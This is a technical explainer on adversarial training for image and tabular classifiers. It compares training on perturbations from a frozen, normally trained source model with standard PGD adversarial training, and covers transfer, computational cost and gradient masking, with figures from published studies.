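# Adversarial training with perturbations taken from a separate, normally trained model

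## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the choice of source model

Adversarial training is a method for making a classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "panda" and "gibbon" or emails into "spam" and "not spam". An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately harmful change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. During adversarial training the classifier sees such inputs paired with their correct labels. In the standard method the changes target the classifier under training, and the trainer recomputes them as it learns. A simpler variant takes the changes from a second, finished model that never saw an adversarial example, and trains a new classifier on them. (Neither has much to do with generative adversarial networks, which use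 the phrase "adversarial training" in a different sense, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out.)

Attacks on simple spam filters go back to at least 2004, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every image they tried on several neural networks, they found a nearly identical version that the network got wrong.

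### Loss and perturbation budget

Write $x$ for an input, which is a list of numbers called features (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels), $y$ for its correct label, and $\theta$ for the classifier's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the classifier is on that input. It is close to zero when the classifier gives the right label with confidence, and large when it gives a wrong one with confidence. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

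$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,[L(\theta, x, y)]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. A clean model is one trained only in this way.

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size. The most common cap limits each feature separately, so that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Typical values are 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The cap is meant to keep the change too small to alter what the picture shows, though real attackers need not respect it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this model of the attacker "highly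 limited", but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails even here will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

### Computing a perturbation in one step or in many

The attacker wants the $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ is a useful guide, since it lists how fast the loss rises as each feature increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

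$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

A classifier with three features is enough to see it work. Suppose the classifier computes the score $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and answers "yes" when the score is positive, with a confidence given by the logistic function. The input $x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6)$ has the correct label "yes". Its score is $1.0 - 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.9$, which corresponds to 71% confidence in "yes" and a loss of 0.34. The gradient of the loss is about $(-0.58, 0.29, -0.14)$, with signs $(-1, +1, -1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, FGSM therefore produces

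$$x^{\text{adv}} = (0.5 - 0.3,\; 0.4 + 0.3,\; 0.6 - 0.3) = (0.2, 0.7, 0.3)$$

The new score is $0.4 - 0.7 + 0.15 = -0.15$. The classifier now answers "no", and the loss has risen to 0.77.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. The score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore argued that many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the output. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

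Neural networks are not linear, so one long step can miss the worst perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any feature that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has only experimental support, since isolated points with higher loss could exist where gradient steps rarely lead.

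### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the form in which people now usually state it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation step finds the worst perturbation of each input for the current weights (a current-model perturbation). The outer step changes the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs. The old perturbations are then no longer the worst ones, so the inner step has to start again. Goodfellow and colleagues had already worked this way with FGSM, continually updating their adversarial examples to match the current model.

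Lowering the loss at one perturbed point may not lower the maximum over all such points. Danskin's theorem shows that it does when the loss is smooth and the inner step finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

The formula is attractive because a small inner maximum for an input guarantees that no perturbation within the budget causes a large loss on that input, whatever method the attacker uses. But PGD only estimates the maximum, so a small estimate does not give this guarantee.

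### What changes with a frozen source model

Now take a clean model with finished weights $\phi$ and freeze it. This is the source model, the model on which the perturbations are computed. For each training input, the attack looks for the perturbation that most damages the source model:

$$\delta_\phi(x,y) = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(\phi, x+\delta, y)$$

A new classifier, starting from fresh weights $\theta$, then trains on the results:

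$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta_\phi(x,y), y)\right]$$

The perturbation $\delta_\phi$ maximises another model's loss, which does not depend on $\theta$, so nothing the new classifier learns can alter it. One could therefore compute every perturbation in advance and store the perturbed images with their correct labels, which reduces the min-max problem to ordinary training on an altered dataset. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) use this formulation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* to analyse their own method, which in practice mixes such fixed perturbations with clean images and perturbations computed on the current model.

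The guarantee goes with the maximisation. Since $\delta_\phi$ is only one of the perturbations within the budget,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_\phi(x,y), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and the left side can fall to zero while the right side stays as large as it likes. In return, the trainer saves computation, and the new classifier loses the opportunity to make its own training attack weaker. That second advantage matters because of gradient masking, a state in which a model's gradients no longer point to harmful perturbations although these still exist.

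### Transfer between models

The method is worth trying only because perturbations made for one model often harm others too, a tendency known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it in 2013 between networks with different architectures, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. On MNIST, perturbations from a network with two layers of 200 units made a network with 100-unit layers err on 20.3% of images. Perturbations from the smaller network made the larger one err on 6.6%. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors in either network. The adversarial perturbations were the smallest that fooled the source network, which probably left little margin for fooling other networks.

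With a full budget, transfer can be nearly complete. Mądry and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on clean CIFAR-10 networks at $\varepsilon = 8$ and applied them to other clean networks of the same family, which differed in width or only in their random starting weights. Accuracy fell from above 92% to between 0.0% and 10.9%. They acknowledge that transfer is easier between such similar networks. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, Tramèr and colleagues used a one-step variant of FGSM. Inception v3, a standard image network, had an error rate of 22.0% on unaltered images, 43.8% on images perturbed using its successor, Inception v4, and 69.6% on images perturbed using Inception v3 itself.

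Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to the similarity of what models learn. To fool a second model, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point in roughly the same direction as that model's gradient. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two linear classifiers that were trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s and learned similar weights. In the three-feature example, a second classifier with the score $1.5x_1 - 1.2x_2 + 0.3x_3$ gives the original input 0.45 and the perturbed input $-0.45$, so the perturbation fools it too, even though it was computed without using that classifier's weights.

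A third classifier has the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 0.8$. Its score is 0.7 on the original input and 0.4 on the perturbed input, so its output is still "yes". But its own FGSM perturbation lowers all three features, to $(0.2, 0.1, 0.3)$, which reduces the score to $-0.2$ and changes the output to "no". On this input, the classifier is therefore robust to the transferred perturbation but not to its own perturbation of the same budget.

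How well perturbations transfer depends on the attack and on both models, including how the source was trained, but the findings are mixed. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found on ImageNet that the perturbations hardest to resist through adversarial training were also less likely to transfer. On CIFAR-10, however, PGD perturbations transferred between clean networks better than FGSM ones did. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, perturbations from PGD-trained networks left clean networks with 72% to 80% accuracy, while those from clean sources lowered accuracy far more. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports the opposite at $\varepsilon = 16$, with adversarially trained sources lowering accuracy more than clean ones in every comparison.

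### Two threat models, and why the attack needs a name

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, can do and knows. The two threat models relevant here differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights, and computes perturbations on it. In a transferred attack, the attacker lacks the weights, computes perturbations on another model and hopes that they also work on the target. Tramèr and colleagues assume this attacker has the training procedure, the architecture and data from the same distribution, but not the random choices made in training or the final weights. A transferred attack is one kind of black-box attack; in other kinds, the attacker queries the target model and uses its outputs.

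Keeping the method secret doesn't count as protection in either case. A defender who trains on perturbations from a clean model should expect attackers to know this and to train similar clean models of their own. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) goes further and requires an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. As Carlini and colleagues note, robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the other way around. The implication holds because a white-box attacker can also use perturbations from other sources.

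Robust accuracy is accuracy on attacked inputs, and by itself the phrase says very little. The following figures all come from one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, at one budget, $\varepsilon = 8$:

| Attack | Source of the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Clean copy of the network | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separate PGD-trained copy | 64.2% |
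| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

Someone who tested this network only with perturbations from a clean model would conclude that the attack lowers its accuracy by about one percentage point, but the drop is more than forty points when the attacker has the weights. Another network of the same design, trained with FGSM, scored 95.1% under white-box FGSM and 0.0% under white-box PGD.

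When a model is trained on fixed perturbations, the most convenient test is to perturb fresh images with the same source model and attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the training attack for evaluation, because a defence can overfit to it. Perturbations from a different normally trained model make a harder test, and a white-box PGD attack is much harder still. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of works in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and found no standard framework for evaluating transferred attacks, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

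We then need to know which attacks a classifier trained on fixed perturbations resists, how much computation the training takes, and how much accuracy it loses on unaltered inputs. Standard adversarial training takes a lot of computation and also lowers accuracy. The PGD-trained network in the table gets 87.3% of unaltered images right, compared with 95.2% for its normally trained counterpart. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues judged that training on attacks from similar networks was not an effective defence in the white-box setting, since PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for the resulting models. They left open how much such training achieves against an attacker who never sees the weights.

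## How the procedure works, and what it costs

Training on fixed perturbations amounts to two ordinary training runs with a round of attacks in between:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way, or download a finished one for the same task. This is the source model.
2. Freeze its weights.
3. Attack the source model on every training input, within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and keep the perturbed inputs.
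4. Label each perturbed input with the correct label of the original, whatever answer the source model gave.
5. Mix in the unaltered inputs in some proportion, or leave them out.
6. Train a new classifier on this dataset from fresh weights, with the usual loss and optimiser.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, used this procedure on census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They used a frozen clean model to make ten PGD-perturbed copies of the training data, then trained another model on those copies and the original data. For data other than images, the trainer also has to decide which features an attack may change. Rivas and Frank let it change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, and kept every categorical field as it was. They included the procedure only as a negative control, and it did far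 worse than training on perturbations from the current model when the attacker had the weights.

### Choosing the perturbations

Most of the evidence on the choices in steps 3 and 5 comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. Its ImageNet experiments used perturbations computed from the model being trained, so applying the results to fixed perturbations takes some inference.

The attack runs once per image, so using ten PGD steps instead of one FGSM step adds little to the total computation. Whether the perturbation would also fool a network other than the source matters more. The ImageNet experiments compared two Inception v3 networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images, at $\varepsilon = 16$ out of 255. Of the images on which FGSM fooled the first network, 56% also fooled the second, compared with 46% for an iterated version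 of FGSM. But the iterated attack fooled the first network more often, and the second network's error rate over all attacked images was nearly the same, 52% for FGSM and 51% for the iterated attack. Training uses all the images, so these overall error rates are more relevant here, and they give no strong reason to prefer either attack.

The attack also needs a direction. FGSM pushes the input away from its correct label. The alternative is to pull it towards the class $y_{LL}$ that the source model, with weights $\phi$, considers least likely:

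$$x^{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\phi, x, y_{LL}))$$

The minus sign lowers the loss for that class.

The least likely class is used to avoid an effect called label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable change to the image, and a network can learn to identify the label from that change. A network trained and tested on FGSM images got 88.7% of them right at $\varepsilon = 8$, but only 76.6% of unaltered images, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. With the least likely class in both training and testing, accuracy was 73.4% on perturbed images and 77.3% on unaltered ones. Iterated attacks did not leak labels either.

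Freezing the source model may not remove the problem. An FGSM perturbation computed on a frozen model still depends on the correct label, and the rule connecting the two stays the same throughout training, which could make it easier to learn. PGD, or a single step towards the least likely class, seems safer. Taking many steps towards the least likely class is a poor choice, since only 13% of the images that fooled the first Inception network this way also fooled the second. Random noise takes less compute than these attacks but isn't an adequate substitute, because networks trained on it were no more robust to FGSM than networks with no adversarial training.

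Networks trained with a single budget $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* therefore recommends a random $\varepsilon$ for each image, and used a bell curve cut off at 0 and 16 to draw it. With FGSM on a frozen source, this requires no extra gradient computations because the signs of the gradient do not depend on $\varepsilon$. The trainer can store them once and multiply them by a new $\varepsilon$ in every epoch (one pass through the training data). PGD computes each gradient at a point that depends on the earlier steps, so a stored PGD perturbation scaled to another budget stays within that budget but may no longer be the most harmful one.

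The share of clean data varies widely. The ImageNet experiments replaced half of each batch with perturbed images, since a larger share added little robustness and lowered clean accuracy by up to a percentage point. They also found it important to include both kinds of image in every batch when the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over the batch. Rivas and Frank used a much smaller share of clean data, with ten perturbed copies for each clean one.

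### Random crops and storage

In each epoch of training an image classifier, the trainer flips some images at random and shifts them by a few pixels, which improves accuracy. The classifier therefore rarely trains on exactly the same version of an image twice, but a stored perturbation is computed for one particular version.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect of keeping perturbations aligned with their images in a related method, which carries perturbations over from one epoch to the next. When they added old perturbations directly to newly cropped CIFAR-10 images, the trained network had 42.6% accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack. When they stored each perturbation on a padded image, so that the two were cropped and flipped together, accuracy rose to 51.0%. Training without random crops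 and flips gave 41.6%.

With a frozen source model, the easy way to keep the perturbation aligned with the image is to perturb the whole image, store the result, and crop it afterwards. A perturbation computed on the whole image may be somewhat weaker than one computed on the crop. The trainer can avoid this by attacking the source model again for every crop, but that loses the saving in computation (see the figures below).

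Storing the perturbed images is a small problem when the images are small. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values, so at one byte each, a perturbed copy of the 50,000 training images takes about 154 MB. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 224 by 224 pixels an uncompressed copy takes about 193 GB. Ordinary JPEG compression would shrink the copy, but it discards fine detail, which is what the perturbation consists of. Storing only the FGSM signs takes one bit per value, or about 19 MB for CIFAR-10 and 24 GB for ImageNet, in addition to the original images.

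### Which early methods used fixed perturbations

Two early experiments resemble the procedure but do not quite match it. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training data. They continuously replaced a random part of the pool with new examples, so the perturbations were not fixed, although some must have been out of date at any time. They also perturbed the outputs of each layer of the network, keeping a separate pool for each, and saw no improvement without these separate pools. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, and test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size regularised by weight decay alone.

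In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) used fixed perturbations when they retrained their networks. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear and stepping to the nearest boundary between classes. The researchers computed these perturbations once for the whole training set, then trained for five more epochs on the perturbed images alone. They continued training the network they had attacked, whereas the full procedure trains a new one.

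The average size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the retrained network grew by about 50% on MNIST and by about 40% for one of the two CIFAR-10 networks. This is a white-box measure. A gain is perhaps less surprising for a network that starts from the source's own weights, since the stored perturbations fit it well at first. The gain doesn't establish resistance at any given perturbation budget, because DeepFool could still fool the network with a somewhat larger change.

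In the same experiment, retraining on FGSM images, with perturbations several times larger than DeepFool's, could lower robustness and raised the test error of every network, in one case from 11.5% to 21.2%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too big. When they tested this by doubling and tripling DeepFool's own perturbations, robustness fell. Some of the enlarged perturbations turned a 1 into something like a 7, which step 4 of the procedure would still label 1.

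In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training, which trains a new classifier on perturbations computed from frozen source models and from the classifier itself. They pointed out that the source models' gradients could be computed in advance for the full training set, but they did not do this.

### Counting the passes

Nearly all the computation in training a neural network goes into forward-backward passes. The forward pass computes the network's output and loss for an image, and the backward pass computes the gradient. Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass per image per epoch, to update the weights. An attack needs one more for each of its steps, and each pass takes about the same amount of computation. With $T$ attack steps, current-model training therefore takes $T+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, according to the textbook *Trustworthy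 Machine Learning* (2023). The finished classifier takes no more computation to use than any other.

For $N$ images and $E$ epochs, the totals are

$$\text{current-model: } N E (T+1) \qquad\qquad \text{fixed: } \underbrace{N E}_{\text{source}} + \underbrace{N T}_{\text{attack}} + \underbrace{N E}_{\text{new classifier}}$$

The number of attack steps multiplies the number of epochs in the first total and is only added in the second. With 50,000 images, 100 epochs and 10 attack steps, this gives the following numbers of passes:

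| Training method | Including training the source | Source already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 million | – |
| Current-model PGD | 55 million | – |
| Fixed PGD perturbations, perturbed data only | 10.5 million | 5.5 million |
| The same plus one clean copy of each image | 15.5 million | 10.5 million |
| Ten perturbed copies plus one clean copy | 65 million | 60 million |
| Frozen source, PGD repeated for every random crop | 60 million | 55 million |

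Using a separate source model therefore reduces computation by a factor of five, or ten if that model is downloaded, but this saving is easy to lose. Training on ten stored perturbed copies plus a clean one, as in Rivas and Frank's experiment, makes each epoch eleven times as long, the same increase that ten-step PGD causes in current-model training. Repeating the attack for every crop also takes at least as much computation as current-model PGD. The figures in the table apply when both networks are the same size and need the same number of epochs; a smaller source model would reduce the computation needed for the attack.

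### Measured times and faster methods

Measured times show the same imbalance. Zheng and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD on one graphics card in 2,027 minutes, of which the attack took 1,813. Ordinary training took 55 minutes. The adversarial run therefore took 37 times as long, rather than the 11 times expected from the number of passes. It probably ran for more epochs, since its weight updates alone took 214 minutes. Fixed perturbations would remove most of the 1,813 minutes spent on the attack.

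Since 2019, however, other methods have also removed much of that extra computation while still taking perturbations from the current model. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights to compute the gradient for the input as well, which adds almost no computation. The method then updates both the weights and the perturbation. Each pass gives only one attack step, so the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row, making the perturbation more harmful each time, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of passes constant.

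On CIFAR-10 with $m = 8$, "free" training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. The resulting network scored 46.8% under 20-step white-box PGD, about a point better than the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and 86.0% on clean images, about a point worse. In the units of the table above, "free" training takes 5 million passes, slightly fewer than training on fixed perturbations takes when the source model already exists.

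A year later Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, went back to a single FGSM step, but started it from a random point within the budget. Each epoch then costs as much as two ordinary ones. They also borrowed two techniques from competitions in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs from hundreds to tens, and arithmetic with fewer digits. These were the costs of reaching 45% accuracy under white-box PGD with 50 steps on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$:

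| Current-model method | Epochs | Passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| "Free" training, $m = 8$ | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step from a random start | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

The times are almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. The shorter schedule saved even more time than the attack that needs less compute, since seven-step PGD with the original code and a larger network took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware.

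A short schedule would also speed up training with fixed perturbations, but by less, because the one-off attack takes the same time regardless of the number of epochs. If 15 epochs were enough for both the source model and the new classifier, the whole procedure, including a seven-step attack, would take 37 passes per image, or about eight minutes at the same speed. Single-step training with a random start takes 30 passes, and its 45% is accuracy against an attacker who has the weights. With a downloaded source model, the fixed method would take 22 passes, making it slightly faster than single-step training. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues needed 12 hours for single-step training, against 52 for the "free" method. But with some settings, including a start from the unaltered image, the accuracy of single-step training under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training.

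### Fixed perturbations for Bayesian networks

The procedure can still save a lot of computation when attacking the classifier itself is compute-intensive. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and draws new weights every time it runs. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) used ten draws per batch for the Bayesian layers, in both training and attacks, so each step of an attack on the model being trained would have needed ten draws. They computed PGD perturbations in advance on an ordinary network with a matching architecture and added them to the training set.

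Their main interest was a different defence, a set of penalties that make the output depend evenly on all pixels instead of heavily on a few. Because they tested the two separately and together, their results also show the effect of fixed perturbations alone. The transferred images came from a public collection of adversarial examples:

| Dataset and training | FGSM, white-box | PGD, white-box | Transferred |
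|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ($\varepsilon = 0.3$), clean data only | 55.2% | 0.9% | 56.4% |
| MNIST, with fixed perturbations | 40.0% | 2.1% | 93.6% |
| MNIST, with penalties | 96.3% | 94.0% | 54.3% |
| MNIST, with both | 97.6% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 ($\varepsilon = 0.03$), clean data only | 12.9% | 5.6% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, with fixed perturbations | 58.8% | 57.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with penalties | 50.2% | 47.7% | 55.2% |
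| CIFAR-10, with both | 73.1% | 72.3% | 84.8% |

On both datasets, training with fixed perturbations greatly improved accuracy on transferred images. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 89.1% to 85.8%. Accuracy against white-box PGD barely improved on MNIST, but it apparently improved a lot on CIFAR-10, to 57.0%, which would be higher than that of the PGD-trained networks above.

That CIFAR-10 figure is hard to believe. When Bender and colleagues raised the budget from 0.015 to 0.07, which is about 18 brightness levels out of 255, the accuracy of the network trained on fixed perturbations fell only from 58.2% to 57.3%. Over the same range, a network trained on current-model perturbations fell from 58.3% to 10.3%. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more, so the nearly constant accuracy suggests gradient masking, meaning that PGD had stopped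 finding the harmful perturbations. Bender and colleagues argue against masking on CIFAR-10 because transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones, whereas the usual sign of masking is that they do more. But this network had trained on perturbations from another model, so one would expect it to resist transferred attacks whether or not its own gradients were useful to an attacker.

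## Why a separate source model can help: gradient masking in single-step training

Adversarial training is much faster with single-step attacks than with PGD, but if the perturbations come from the classifier being trained, it can reach a low training loss without becoming robust. Tramèr and colleagues described this failure in 2017, and it was their main reason for also taking perturbations from frozen models.

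### Two ways to reach a low loss

When FGSM replaces the search for the worst perturbation, adversarial training becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y)\right], \qquad \delta_\theta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The weights $\theta$ appear in two places. They determine how the classifier labels the perturbed input, and they also determine the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible model can therefore minimise this loss in two very different ways. At a robust minimum, FGSM finds something close to the worst perturbation, and even that does little harm:

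$$L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

At what they call a degenerate minimum, the loss on FGSM inputs is low only because FGSM has become a bad attack on this model:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_\theta, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues compare this effect, called gradient masking, to reward hacking, in which a learning system maximises its formal objective in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

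A single feature is enough to show how a small bend in the loss can do this. Suppose that changing the feature by $\delta$ gives the loss

$$\ell(\delta) = 0.3 + 0.3\,\delta - 10\,\delta^3$$

and that the budget is 0.3. The slope at $\delta = 0$ is positive, so FGSM raises the feature by 0.3. But the loss rises only a little before it falls, and it ends at 0.12, below the 0.30 of the unaltered input. The worst perturbation is $-0.3$, where the loss is 0.48. Training on FGSM inputs would never include that point.

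The perturbation can instead come from a frozen source model with weights $\phi$. If the source model's gradient points towards $-0.3$, the new classifier trains at $-0.3$, and it can lower its loss there only by classifying that input better. Changing the shape of its own loss near the unaltered input makes no difference, because training doesn't use the new classifier's gradient there to choose the perturbation.

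This removes the incentive for gradient masking but doesn't guarantee a robust minimum. He, Li and colleagues (2023) make the stronger claim in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that perturbations that don't depend on the network's own weights can give it only black-box robustness.

### Measurements on ImageNet

The Inception v3 network that *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* trained on ImageNet seems to have ended up near a degenerate minimum. Its training data mixed clean images with images perturbed by one step towards the least likely class. At $\varepsilon = 16$, it classified 73.9% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 29.5% for a normally trained network, but only 1.5% under an iterated version of the attack. Kurakin and colleagues reported this weakness but expected some protection against transferred attacks, because iterated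 perturbations transferred less well.

Tramèr and colleagues examined the same network. On 1,000 test images, they compared the loss caused by the single-step attack with the loss caused by an iterated attack. They call the first as a share of the second the approximation ratio. The iterated attack stands in for the true maximum, which they could not compute, so the true ratios can only be lower. They made the same measurement on a larger network, Inception ResNet v2:

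| Training | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 19% | 17% |
| With current-model single-step perturbations | 7% | 8% |
| With perturbations from two frozen models as well | 13% | 14% |
| With perturbations from three frozen models as well | 18% | – |

Training Inception v3 on its own perturbations cut the ratio by almost two thirds. It also made the perturbations from single-step and multi-step attacks less alike. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Even on the normally trained network, a single step only roughly approximated the worst perturbation.

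One might suspect that the trained network's loss had simply become flat, which would be a good thing. But its average gradient was larger than the clean network's, 0.17 against 0.10. The error rates at $\varepsilon = 16$ also point to masking:

| Attack | Clean Inception v3 | Trained on its own single-step perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% |
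| One gradient step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step, white-box | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps, white-box | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The white-box attack was much stronger than the transferred one on the clean network, as expected, but weaker on the adversarially trained network. Three other source models gave nearly the same transferred error rate on the adversarially trained network, between 35.2% and 35.9%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists this reversal among the signs of gradient masking.

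The random step explains why the white-box attack had failed. It moves every feature by $\alpha$ in a random direction before the attacker computes the gradient, then spends the rest of the budget on the gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y))$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is random noise, drawn separately for each feature. The ImageNet attack used $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ and stepped towards the least likely class instead. In the one-feature example, a random step to $-0.15$ reaches a point where the slope is negative, and the gradient step then goes on to the worst perturbation at $-0.3$. (A random step to $+0.15$ only leads back to the start.)

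On the trained Inception v3, an attack with a random first step produced an error rate of 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for one with a gradient first step. The gradient near the image was therefore a worse guide to harmful perturbations than a random direction. Masking was less severe in Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps produced a higher error rate (41.6%) than the random-step attack (37.5%).

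Perturbations from the adversarially trained Inception v3 were also weak against other networks, so the model had done more than memorise how to handle one attack. They gave a clean Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from a clean Inception v3. On MNIST, FGSM training reduced the approximation ratios of two convolutional networks from 17% and 25% to 0%. The ratio for a fully connected network, which was closer to linear, fell only from 49% to 16%.

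Adding frozen sources brought the ratio most of the way back, and two gradient steps again did more damage than the random-step attack. With two frozen sources, about a third of the perturbations came from the current model, and with three, about a quarter. The ratio rose as this share fell, but the number of sources rose at the same time, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Tramèr and colleagues give most of the credit to separating the source from the model being trained, but they didn't train an ImageNet network on frozen sources alone. The better gradients also didn't make the networks robust to white-box iterated attacks, which fooled them about as often as before.

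### Does a frozen source prevent label leaking?

Label leaking, where a network does better on FGSM images than on clean ones, overlaps with gradient masking. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* defines a leaked label as one that the model gets right when the attack used the correct label, and wrong when the attack did not. By this definition, Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 MNIST classifier leaked 79 labels in a test set of 10,000, too few to notice among the many errors the attack caused.

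Kurakin and colleagues attributed label leaking to the attack's use of the correct label. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found leaking even without correct labels, and *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found it in networks trained on steps towards the least likely class. The 2017 paper proposes instead that, after single-step training, the gradients at the clean and the perturbed image can point in slightly opposite directions, so the attack lowers the loss. This happens in the one-feature example, where FGSM lowers the loss from 0.30 to 0.12.

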